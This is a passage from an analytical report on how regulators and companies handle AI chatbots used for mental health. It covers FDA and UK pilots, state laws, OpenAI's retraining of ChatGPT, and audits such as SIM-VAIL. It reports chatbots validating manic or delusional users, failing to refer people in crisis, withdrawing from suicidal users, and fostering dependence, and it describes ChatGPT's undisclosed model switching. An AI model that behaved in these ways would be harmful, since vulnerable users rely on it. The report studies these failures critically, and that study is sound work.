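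### Comments on the scheme

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies filed hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but finds the line between giving information and directing action too vague (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It also fears sudden jumps in the FDA's requirements. If a slightly more directive product needs far more evidence, the Chamber argues, companies will design products to stay just under the line instead of making them safer.

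This already happens at the boundary between devices and other products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in healthcare are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Clearer rules for devices won't change that as long as products that aren't classed as devices are exempt from all of them.

The Chamber also asks the FDA not to assume that a function is riskier because patients use it directly. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the agency had suggested stronger controls for such functions because patients may not recognise a mistake. The Chamber has a point about a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment, where the doctor can correct an error. The FDA's assumption is more reasonable for a therapy chatbot, because nobody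 checks the reply before the user reads it and depression can make a hopeless answer seem true.

The proposal that could matter most to specialist chatbots is for regulators to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because the cost of early trials can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring a product with a million users might also reveal rare harms that trials are too small to detect. But the first users would bear more of the risk, and even if a company reads its chatbot's conversations, it often can't find out what happened to the users afterwards. Lenz adds that the FDA has endorsed this approach in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to follow it in practice.

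### AI therapy before authorisation

The FDA is already making a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Companies can offer certain digital devices to Medicare patients without prior authorisation while they collect data on how well the devices work. *Access Unlocked Part 2*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that a product must meet the legal definition of a device, pose no serious risk, and form part of outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. Patients must also give a special form of consent. The FDA may choose up to ten manufacturers for behavioural health, which includes depression and anxiety.

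By August 2026 the FDA had chosen two companies for its pilot, MedTech Dive reported. SonderMind will offer an app to use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic, a London company, offers Unpacked, in which patients with depression or anxiety have scheduled 20-minute telephone calls with an AI voice that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the company gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

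The best published evidence is a randomised study of Limbic's software in Nature Medicine, which Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes. The software works with a general language model. It screens the patient's messages, decides what the therapy should do next and checks each reply before the patient hears it. The researchers assigned 227 volunteers to a session with a human therapist, a general model alone, or the same model with Limbic's software. Clinicians then rated the transcripts for skill in cognitive behavioural therapy, without knowing which type of session each came from. The model averaged 3.2 alone and 4.5 with Limbic's software, scoring higher than the human therapists only with the software.

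The trials of Therabot and the tests of Ash lacked this comparison with the bare base model. The researchers repeated it with four base models. The models varied in quality on their own but performed about equally well inside Limbic's software, so a specialist's design can make up for some of the weaknesses of its base model. However, each volunteer had only one session, and none had reported a risk of self-harm. The ratings also measured how much a session looked like good therapy, not whether the person got better.

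The two services exclude many of the people this report is most concerned with. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder, dementia or an eating disorder, and frail people over 80. SonderMind's app excludes people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. These limits are sensible for an unproven treatment, but a patient who was not suicidal at the first session may become so by the fifth. Limbic's detector for risky messages had an F1 score of 0.69 in testing. If its sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal, it would miss about three in ten such messages, and the supervising clinician might not get an alert.

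Innolitics concludes that the FDA must have found the clinical evidence sufficient to let Unpacked reach patients, but the FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. A general assistant that refers someone to Unpacked should therefore not describe it as FDA-approved.

### Why Woebot closed

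Woebot was an early therapy chatbot whose replies were written by people, not generated by a model. Its consumer app closed on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the app closed mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation was costly and difficult. The company also wanted to use large language models, which the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate.

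The FDA did not order the closure. Woebot Health had spent years preparing a separate product for postpartum depression, and in 2021 the agency gave it "breakthrough" status, which offers a company closer contact with reviewers but is not an authorisation. The consumer app could have stayed on sale as a wellness product, as Wysa's has. Darcy's account therefore explains why the company could not turn the chatbot into an authorised treatment, but only partly why it gave up the existing app. An app without a medical claim is hard to sell to insurers, and by 2025 it was also competing with free general-purpose assistants. Those pressures probably contributed, although Darcy put more weight on the FDA.

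Woebot's scripted replies would have been much easier to test than a generative chatbot's, since reviewers could read every one. If authorisation was too expensive even for Woebot's maker, small companies whose chatbots generate new replies each time will find it harder to get.

### Why Ash left the UK

Slingshot AI launched Ash in the UK in July 2025 and withdrew it in January 2026, after months of talks with regulators. Its chief executive told users there was no "clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". The quotation comes from slides by Megan Coder, a vice president of the Society for Digital Mental Health, who attributes the withdrawal to regulatory ambiguity, not a safety failure. She advocates for products like Ash and gives only the company's side.

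The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance in February 2025 on when digital mental health products count as medical devices. As in the United States, this depends largely on the purpose the maker states in its labelling, instructions and advertising. The MHRA also considers what the software does, so a digital leaflet about depression is less likely to count as a device than software that assesses the reader and adapts a treatment to them.

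Ash is hard to classify under that test because Slingshot calls it a wellbeing app but trained it in several schools of therapy. A regulator could reasonably ask whether it has a medical purpose. Slingshot's own choices therefore created part of the ambiguity. The company could have made a medical claim and applied for certification, or made Ash less like therapy.

A UK company can take the medical route, as Limbic did when it had its therapy chatbot certified as a Class IIa device, a moderate-risk category in which an independent body checks the maker's evidence. But Limbic works through health services, while Slingshot offers Ash directly to consumers. Slingshot complained that there was no clear path for products between ordinary wellness and treatment, and Limbic's certification doesn't solve that problem.

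Slingshot surveyed its UK users after Ash closed. Coder reports that 27% had turned to general-purpose AI and 26% had no support at all. Her slides don't give the number of respondents or show what the other 47% did, though she notes that most users did not move to a therapist. The figures suggest that removing a specialist product sends some of its users to the products that regulators examine least. If Ash was safer than those products, as Slingshot's own tests suggest, the uncertainty may have left these users worse off.

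The MHRA has since begun to address the gap. On 23 November 2026 it launched a test programme with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to use. In the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), the two bodies invite developers to work with regulators, clinicians and people who have had mental health problems on how to assess these products. The MHRA acknowledges that some chatbots people use for mental health may be medical devices and others may not. It cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

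The next company in Slingshot's position may get an earlier answer through the programme, but the programme has only just opened for applications and does not change the law. The MHRA has advised the public to check what a product claims to do, who it is for and what evidence supports it. That is sound advice for choosing an app, but it is less useful to someone who asks a general assistant for help with a cover letter and later starts talking to it about suicide.

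### The European Union

EU device law similarly does not count lifestyle and wellbeing software as a medical device, or general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A chatbot sold to treat severe depression could be in a high class because of the risk of suicide. Other medical software is in Class I, where makers mostly certify their own products.

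The AI Act adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. These duties were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply fully. Coder writes that this deadline applies to ChatGPT, but OpenAI has released several newer models since August 2025.

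Other parts of the act apply whatever a maker claims. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI. The act also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A companion chatbot that used a lonely teenager's attachment to keep them talking might break that rule, but a company would not break it just because its chatbot missed signs that a user was suicidal.

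### State laws that apply without a medical claim

Several US states regulate chatbots according to what they do. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition applies whether or not the maker promises companionship. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, but could well cover a general assistant that remembers its users and talks about their feelings.

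The operator of a companion chatbot must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the procedure on its website and, from July 2027, report each year how often it made such referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has had a similar crisis referral duty for AI companions since November 2025.

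In the earlier example, California would require the therapy chatbot, the wellness app and the general assistant to provide a referral if the user mentioned suicide, if each could sustain a relationship with the user. Because this rule depends on what a chatbot can do, it closes part of the gap left by rules based on intended use. But it doesn't require evidence that referrals help or that the rest of the conversation is safe. The annual reports will include the number of referrals, but not how many people followed them or how many at-risk users chatbots missed.

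Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and Steptoe reports that Rhode Island followed in June 2026. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may offer therapy. They can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois ban's limits on what a therapist may hand over to AI depend on what the AI does. The law appears to forbid Unpacked, in which an AI voice delivers therapy under a clinician's supervision, even though the FDA allows it in a federal pilot. For products that consumers use by themselves, claims still matter, because the law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A general assistant that never calls itself a therapist can probably continue to suggest a walk with a friend,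 while a specialist that presents the same advice as therapy can't. The Illinois law may therefore favour general assistants more than federal device law does.

Utah's law on mental health chatbots is a compromise that covers a product if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and either the supplier says it can provide therapy or a reasonable person would believe it can. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by wording its claims carefully. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a general assistant leads users to believe it can provide therapy, so companies may not know whether the law applies to them until a court decides.

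Courts are also considering harm from products that made no medical claim. Steptoe counts a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms. A San Francisco court is handling them together. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, which hosts chatbots with different personalities, for practising medicine without a licence. The state alleges that some chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. These cases could make companies improve their general assistants, but lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed, and courts may take years to establish what the company should have done.

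### Whether the rules punish validation

Coder argues that regulators are putting pressure on the wrong products. Companies that build AI for mental health pay for clinical studies and safety tests, and then are left unsure whether their product counts as a medical device. General-purpose assistants reach far more people without having to prove anything about their effects on mental health. Ash's withdrawal and Darcy's explanation for Woebot's closure both fit this argument.

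The argument is strongest on what companies may tell the public. Suppose two wellness apps help people with low mood, but only one has a good randomised trial showing that it relieves depression. Advertising that result is a medical claim, so its maker would need authorisation. The other company loses nothing by promising only to "support your wellbeing". If the first company avoids the medical claim, users see two similar descriptions and can't tell which app has evidence behind it. A company has less reason to pay for a trial if it can't advertise the result without years of further work.

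It is reasonable to require strict proof of a medical claim because the claim changes what people do. Someone who believes that an app treats depression may put off seeing a doctor or stop taking medication, and a doctor may recommend the app instead of another treatment. If the claim is false, the person loses the help they would otherwise have had. Most published trials of therapy chatbots are too short and too small to provide that proof.

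Lighter rules for specialist products would also help some that don't deserve them. Coder's slides describe purpose-built AI as clinically tested and equipped to detect a crisis, although she notes that a product must meet those requirements to be called purpose-built. If a regulator had relaxed its demands for any company with a specialist purpose and some research, Wysa would have qualified, even though it missed warning signs in the tests with teenage accounts.

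The rules also don't penalise companies for validating their products. Slingshot and Wysa have both published research while selling wellness apps, and Limbic's studies helped it obtain UK certification and a place in the FDA's pilot. The heavier rules apply when a company claims its product treats an illness. This doesn't justify asking so little of general assistants, because even without a medical claim, users may rely on them just as heavily when the conversation itself seems knowledgeable and kind.

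A fairer system would set a basic safety requirement for every chatbot that people can use for emotional support. Each maker would have to test how its finished product responds to a crisis, including in long conversations, and publish the results. California's referral duty is a small step in that direction. The FDA could not easily impose such a requirement on products outside device law, so Congress or the states would probably have to do it. Ash and ChatGPT would then face the same safety tests, and Slingshot would need a clinical trial only if it wanted to claim that Ash treats depression.

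## OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT for conversations about distress

Device law doesn't require OpenAI to show how ChatGPT treats people in distress, but families had begun to sue AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a case involving an American teenager, but committed to improving replies to users who show warning signs. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version retrained for conversations about distress. This is the clearest example of a company trying to make one general assistant safer for everyone. There is good evidence that general assistants now handle an obvious crisis better, but much less evidence about harm that builds up slowly.

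### How clinicians shaped the replies

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a 120-day programme of safety work. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also from OpenAI, is the main account of the retraining. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the retraining. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, while others rated different models' replies or advised on the general approach.

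OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside experts review its definitions. Each guide describes the signs of one kind of distress and what a good or bad reply looks like. OpenAI used these guides to train the model and to measure the result. It did this training in post-training, when a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text.

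The retraining covered suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers a calming exercise, suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or the 988 crisis line, and asks what feels most frightening. In another example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace it. It then asks why talking to it feels easier. That question may be useful, but it also gives the user a reason to continue the conversation.

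At the same time, OpenAI made crisis lines easier to reach, added reminders to take breaks, and began switching some sensitive conversations to safer models.

### The reported reductions

To measure the improvement, OpenAI estimated how often replies in real use fell short of its guides, asked clinicians to review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, and had language models grade replies to over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

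| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poor replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies according to automated graders, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The figures for real use matter most, but OpenAI gives only the relative change. A 65% fall could take the rate of poor replies from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%, which would leave users at very different levels of risk. The fall for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of new product safeguards, so it is not due to the training alone.

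The automated scores rose steeply partly because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The old model was bound to score low on them, and almost any new model would have done better on some. The graders also apply OpenAI's own policies, so the scores measure how well the model learned those policies, not whether the policies are right.

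Clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer unacceptable replies to difficult conversations than GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the 61% to 94% drop on the automated tests. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because they use different older models as baselines, but the clinicians' ratings are the safer guide. By those ratings, the new model still gave unacceptable replies 48% to 61% as often as GPT-4o.

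The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of this agreement, since two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. When experts disagree about a reply, a company with one default model has to choose one approach for all its users.

Changing the default model also affects people who use it for unrelated tasks, such as spreadsheets. After retraining, the model's accuracy on a test of 4,000 factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Differences this small may be noise, but a company that retrains a general assistant for a minority of its users needs to check for them.

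### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI also estimated how many people have these conversations. It now reports more than a billion weekly users (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026), so the table also shows how many people its 2025 percentages would represent out of a billion.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
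| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't simply be added together.

The estimates are very uncertain because the signs are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users (a specificity of about 99.9%), its false alarms alone would exceed the whole estimate for psychosis and mania and equal two-thirds of the estimate for suicide. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. It gives no sensitivity or specificity for its detectors, so outsiders can't correct the figures.

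The estimates could also be too low. The suicide figure counts only users who gave explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at their plans or hide them. It also covers a single week, so the number over a year will be much higher if different people are in crisis each week.

### What OpenAI reports for later models

OpenAI added tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard checks before release, including those for GPT-5.1. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on the company's tests of self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. Yet GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did much worse than GPT-5 in the tests by Stamatis and colleagues. Those tests left out ChatGPT's own safeguards, so both sets of results may be correct.

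In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported results on harder tests, which use conversations about self-harm or violence where the danger is clear only from the whole conversation, not from any single message. Astra made significant gains on these tests. It was also less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, so the gains didn't come just from making the model more cautious. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards because its tests and graders change, so the cards can't show how much ChatGPT has improved since October 2025.

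Astra also has stricter rules for users who appear to be under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas of the company's tests for teenagers. But in October, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

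OpenAI has since widened its tests beyond emergencies. It worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that also covers realistic conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the benchmark alongside tests in which simulated users try to provoke a bad reply.

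### Outside tests of ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information on how real users seek mental health support, which helped make the simulated users in its tests more realistic. The two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differ from the bare models that most researchers test.

Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggle with less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide, where a novelist and a person planning their own death can send the same request.

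*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found another weakness. Chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Developers therefore have to teach chatbots to make referrals as well as to detect a crisis.

### How harm builds up in the SIM-VAIL audit

A chatbot can also do harm through a series of replies that each seem kind. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit built to study this. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which ordinary support strengthens the thoughts or habits that keep a person ill.

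The researchers created 30 profiles of simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims included getting a belief confirmed, seeking permission for something risky, and becoming close to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was told to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. It was not allowed to ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

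Each profile was used in three conversations with each of nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1. This produced 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Language models then rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

Behaviour was most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania, and least concerning with those who had OCD. On average it became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly for psychosis and mania. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, while others deteriorated gradually, went wrong early, or became concerning and then recovered. Simulated users with the same six aims but no mental health problem got replies that were much less concerning.

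The loop for mania shows how this can happen. A user describes an exciting plan that leaves little time for sleep, and the chatbot responds with enthusiasm. The user feels encouraged, sleeps even less and comes back with a bigger plan. *Technological folie à deux* adds that the chatbot's replies depend on the whole conversation so far, so beliefs it has helped to strengthen shape its later replies.

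Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by going back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, one that scored at least 7. In one experiment, they replaced the user's previous message with a calmer one, and the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. Some of the rise in scores over a conversation may therefore come from a simulated user who keeps pushing. In another experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. Its later replies were also safer for at least five exchanges. This means that one bad reply makes the next ones worse, though the effect was modest, at about 0.4 points.

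Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, which might have favoured Claude. The researchers therefore retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9, which they consider low enough to rule out favouritism. But they did not retest the other models this way, so Sonnet 4.5's 1.9 and GPT-5's 3.02 came from different judges. Claude's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

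The automated judge's ratings are about as reliable as one clinician's. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of exchanges, their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and only 0.41 with each other's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

SIM-VAIL can't show whether OpenAI's October retraining worked, because it didn't compare ChatGPT before and after the retraining, and it tested models without the apps around them. The University of Oxford also cautions that the audit is a deliberate stress test and doesn't estimate how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. The audit's conversations are also short, at ten exchanges. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. OpenAI says its October models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for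 their difficulty, but doesn't say whether that means 95% of replies or of conversations. If it means replies, and failures are independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 64% chance of at least one failure at 95% reliability.

### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

A chatbot can also fail people by withdrawing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues found this in OLMo-2-32b, an openly available general-purpose model roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini. They did not test ChatGPT.

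The researchers recruited 43 American mental health professionals and trainees to play fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. After every reply, the clinician noted which of the five qualities that Saltz and Leibowicz list for a good reply were present, including naming the risk and inviting the person to keep talking.

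Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It suggested a specific resource in 41% of replies but invited the client to keep talking in only 14%. As the danger became clearer over the conversation, the model acknowledged the risk more often but became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. By the seventh message, it was only 16% as likely to do so as at the start.

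Judd and colleagues argue that someone who has told a chatbot what they can't tell anyone else may feel rejected when it pulls back, and may stop looking for help. They cite clinical research in which asking about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. However, every message in their experiment added a new risk factor, so the conversation grew both longer and more alarming. Without a comparison using seven ordinary messages, they can't tell which change made the model pull back. The result also comes from a single model, and newer ones may behave differently.

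The study identifies a failure that many safety tests would miss or even reward. Stamatis and colleagues used the campaign group's test, which penalizes a model for encouraging users to continue. SIM-VAIL penalizes models for inviting dependence, while Judd and colleagues penalize them for withdrawing. Developers therefore have to train a model to keep talking to someone in danger without leading them to rely on it alone.

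### When the same reassurance helps one user and harms another

Suppose someone with a passing worry asks a general assistant whether they could catch a disease from touching a hospital door handle. An honest answer that the risk is low, with advice to wash their hands, is enough to reassure them.

The other person has OCD and is terrified of contamination. The same answer relieves them for a few minutes, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again when the doubt returns. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026), an earlier version of the SIM-VAIL paper, gives reassurance about contamination as an example of such a loop. A therapist would usually help this person live with the doubt instead of trying to remove it.

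Someone with a simple health question and someone who compulsively seeks reassurance can send an assistant exactly the same message. If a company trains the assistant to reassure, it may feed the second person's compulsion, but if it trains the assistant to withhold reassurance, the first person gets an evasive answer. Better wording can't fully solve this problem because the messages are identical.

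None of the three areas in OpenAI's October retraining covers this pattern. In SIM-VAIL, OCD and requests for reassurance both produced some of the least concerning behaviour, but a compulsion that develops over weeks would hardly show in ten exchanges. When Weilnhammer and colleagues separated the different kinds of risk, they found that conversations about OCD leaned towards reassurance, avoidance and dependence, which an overall score could easily hide.

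### Adapting without a diagnosis

An assistant may be able to avoid worsening a user's OCD without knowing that the user has it. It could answer a question plainly the first time. If the user asked again without adding anything new, it could mention that it had already answered and ask whether the doubt kept coming back. This rule would apply to everyone who repeats a question. A mistake would do little harm, since a person who had merely misread the answer could say so.

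Weilnhammer and colleagues propose a more general version, in which a classifier checks each turn for early signs of escalation and the system rewrites a risky reply before the user sees it. Their experiment with safer replies suggests this could help. But they knew where each conversation had gone wrong because a judge had already scored it, whereas a live product would have to detect the problem as it happened.

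Repeated questions are harder to notice when people start new conversations, because an assistant without memory can't see that they have asked before. ChatGPT now has "safety summaries", which help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests, OpenAI found that everyday replies were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between the two. So far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. To extend them to OCD, OpenAI would have to record, for example, that a user often seeks reassurance about contamination, which comes close to a diagnosis.

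Users could instead tell the assistant what they need. Someone in treatment for OCD might ask it never to reassure them about germs, and it could follow that instruction in every later chat. This gives the person control over the label, but it helps only those who already understand their condition. The assistant would also have to keep following the instruction when the person's doubt is at its worst and they ask for an exception.

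## ChatGPT's automatic switching of models in sensitive conversations

In late September 2025, OpenAI began switching models in the middle of ChatGPT conversations. If a message touched on a sensitive subject, another model answered it, whichever model the user had selected. The retrained default model that arrived days later could not help people who had chosen a different one. Some paying subscribers, for example, still used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had brought back after they complained about losing it. Switching put something like a specialist inside the general assistant, and users did not have to install anything or explain themselves again. But many of those who noticed were angry, and OpenAI has not published evidence that the switching itself reduced harm.

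### From detection to reply and back

OpenAI switched models using a router it already had. At launch, it described GPT-5 as combining a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon also use the router for conversations with signs of "acute distress". Users noticed unexplained switches on 27 September. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that a test was under way, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

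If the job applicant from the start of this report were using GPT-4o to work on the cover letter and then wrote that they wanted to die, by OpenAI's account the router would detect the risk and send that message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects. The reply would appear in the same chat with no notice that another model wrote it, although ChatGPT would name the active model if the applicant asked. The router assesses each message separately, so if the next one were about the letter's closing paragraph, GPT-4o would answer again.

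OpenAI did not explain what makes the router switch models. Its September announcement mentioned acute distress, but Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which could include a large share of personal conversations. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be.

Users tried to work out for themselves how ChatGPT switched models. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined technical data from 48 exchanges between one user and ChatGPT. Some replies were labelled as coming from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented. GPT-5 answered when the user asked the chatbot to distil its last reply, but the safety model answered when they began much the same request with "That's amazing, Nexus" (their name for the chatbot). Lex concluded that the router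 reacted to affection as well as distress.

The label is good evidence that a separate model existed. The evidence for why the switches happened is much weaker, because the two requests came at different points in one user's conversation and the router's choice depends partly on context. A better test would send each version of the request dozens of times in new chats. The switching Lex found may also have been deliberate policy rather than a mistake. Emotional reliance on ChatGPT was one of the risks OpenAI was working on that autumn, so the company may have wanted the stricter model to handle affectionate messages to a named persona.

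Another user's experience seems to contradict OpenAI's description of the switch as temporary. In the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that long chats moved to a more limited model and stayed there regardless of what the subscriber wrote. This could have been a bug, as the subscriber suspected. It would look the same to the user if the router bases its decision partly on earlier messages, since one emotional passage might then cause it to switch every message that follows.

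### Why a reasoning model might answer better

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it replies. OpenAI trains these models with a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches them the text of safety rules and how to apply them before answering. OpenAI said that in its tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

Switching to a reasoning model could plausibly help in a crisis. A fast model might treat a question about medicine doses as a request for facts, while a model that first reviews the conversation has a better chance of connecting it with a remark about hopelessness an hour earlier. But following rules consistently is useful only if the rules are good, and resisting manipulation has little to do with comforting someone. Reasoning also takes time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the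 most powerful reasoning models often need several minutes, which is a long time for a person who has just said they want to die.

OpenAI soon dropped the reasoning model from most of these switches. On 3 October, it reported in its *Model Release Notes* that the retrained fast model, GPT-5 Instant, performed "just as well" on such questions as the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, ChatGPT sent sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic setting or a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. GPT-5 Instant was also ChatGPT's default model, so less than a week after Turley's statement, most users had what the switch was supposed to provide without needing to be switched.

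### What OpenAI measured

The release notes give no figures for the claim that the two models performed equally well. OpenAI's technical report on the October update compares only the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. It doesn't test GPT-5 Thinking or compare conversations with and without a switch. OpenAI attributes the fall in poor replies to the retrained model and, for suicide and self-harm, also to other safeguards. Those safeguards may include switching, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

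The closest thing to evidence for switching is the clinicians' finding that the new GPT-5 gave fewer unacceptable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. Moving a user's message from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Instant would have made the same change of model, so the finding is a reasonable argument for switching when the detector is right. It doesn't show how often the detector was right, or whether people kept talking after the tone changed.

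OpenAI could test whether switching models helps without withholding help from anyone. For a sample of flagged messages, it could have both models write a reply, send the user only the safer model's, and ask clinicians to compare the two without knowing which model wrote each. To learn how people react, it could randomise switching only in borderline cases, where it is unclear whether a switch helps, and measure how many users continue the conversation or open a link to a crisis line.

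### What has become of the switch

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, a successor to the model that had been receiving sensitive messages since October. Switching these users between the two models for safety would have made little difference.

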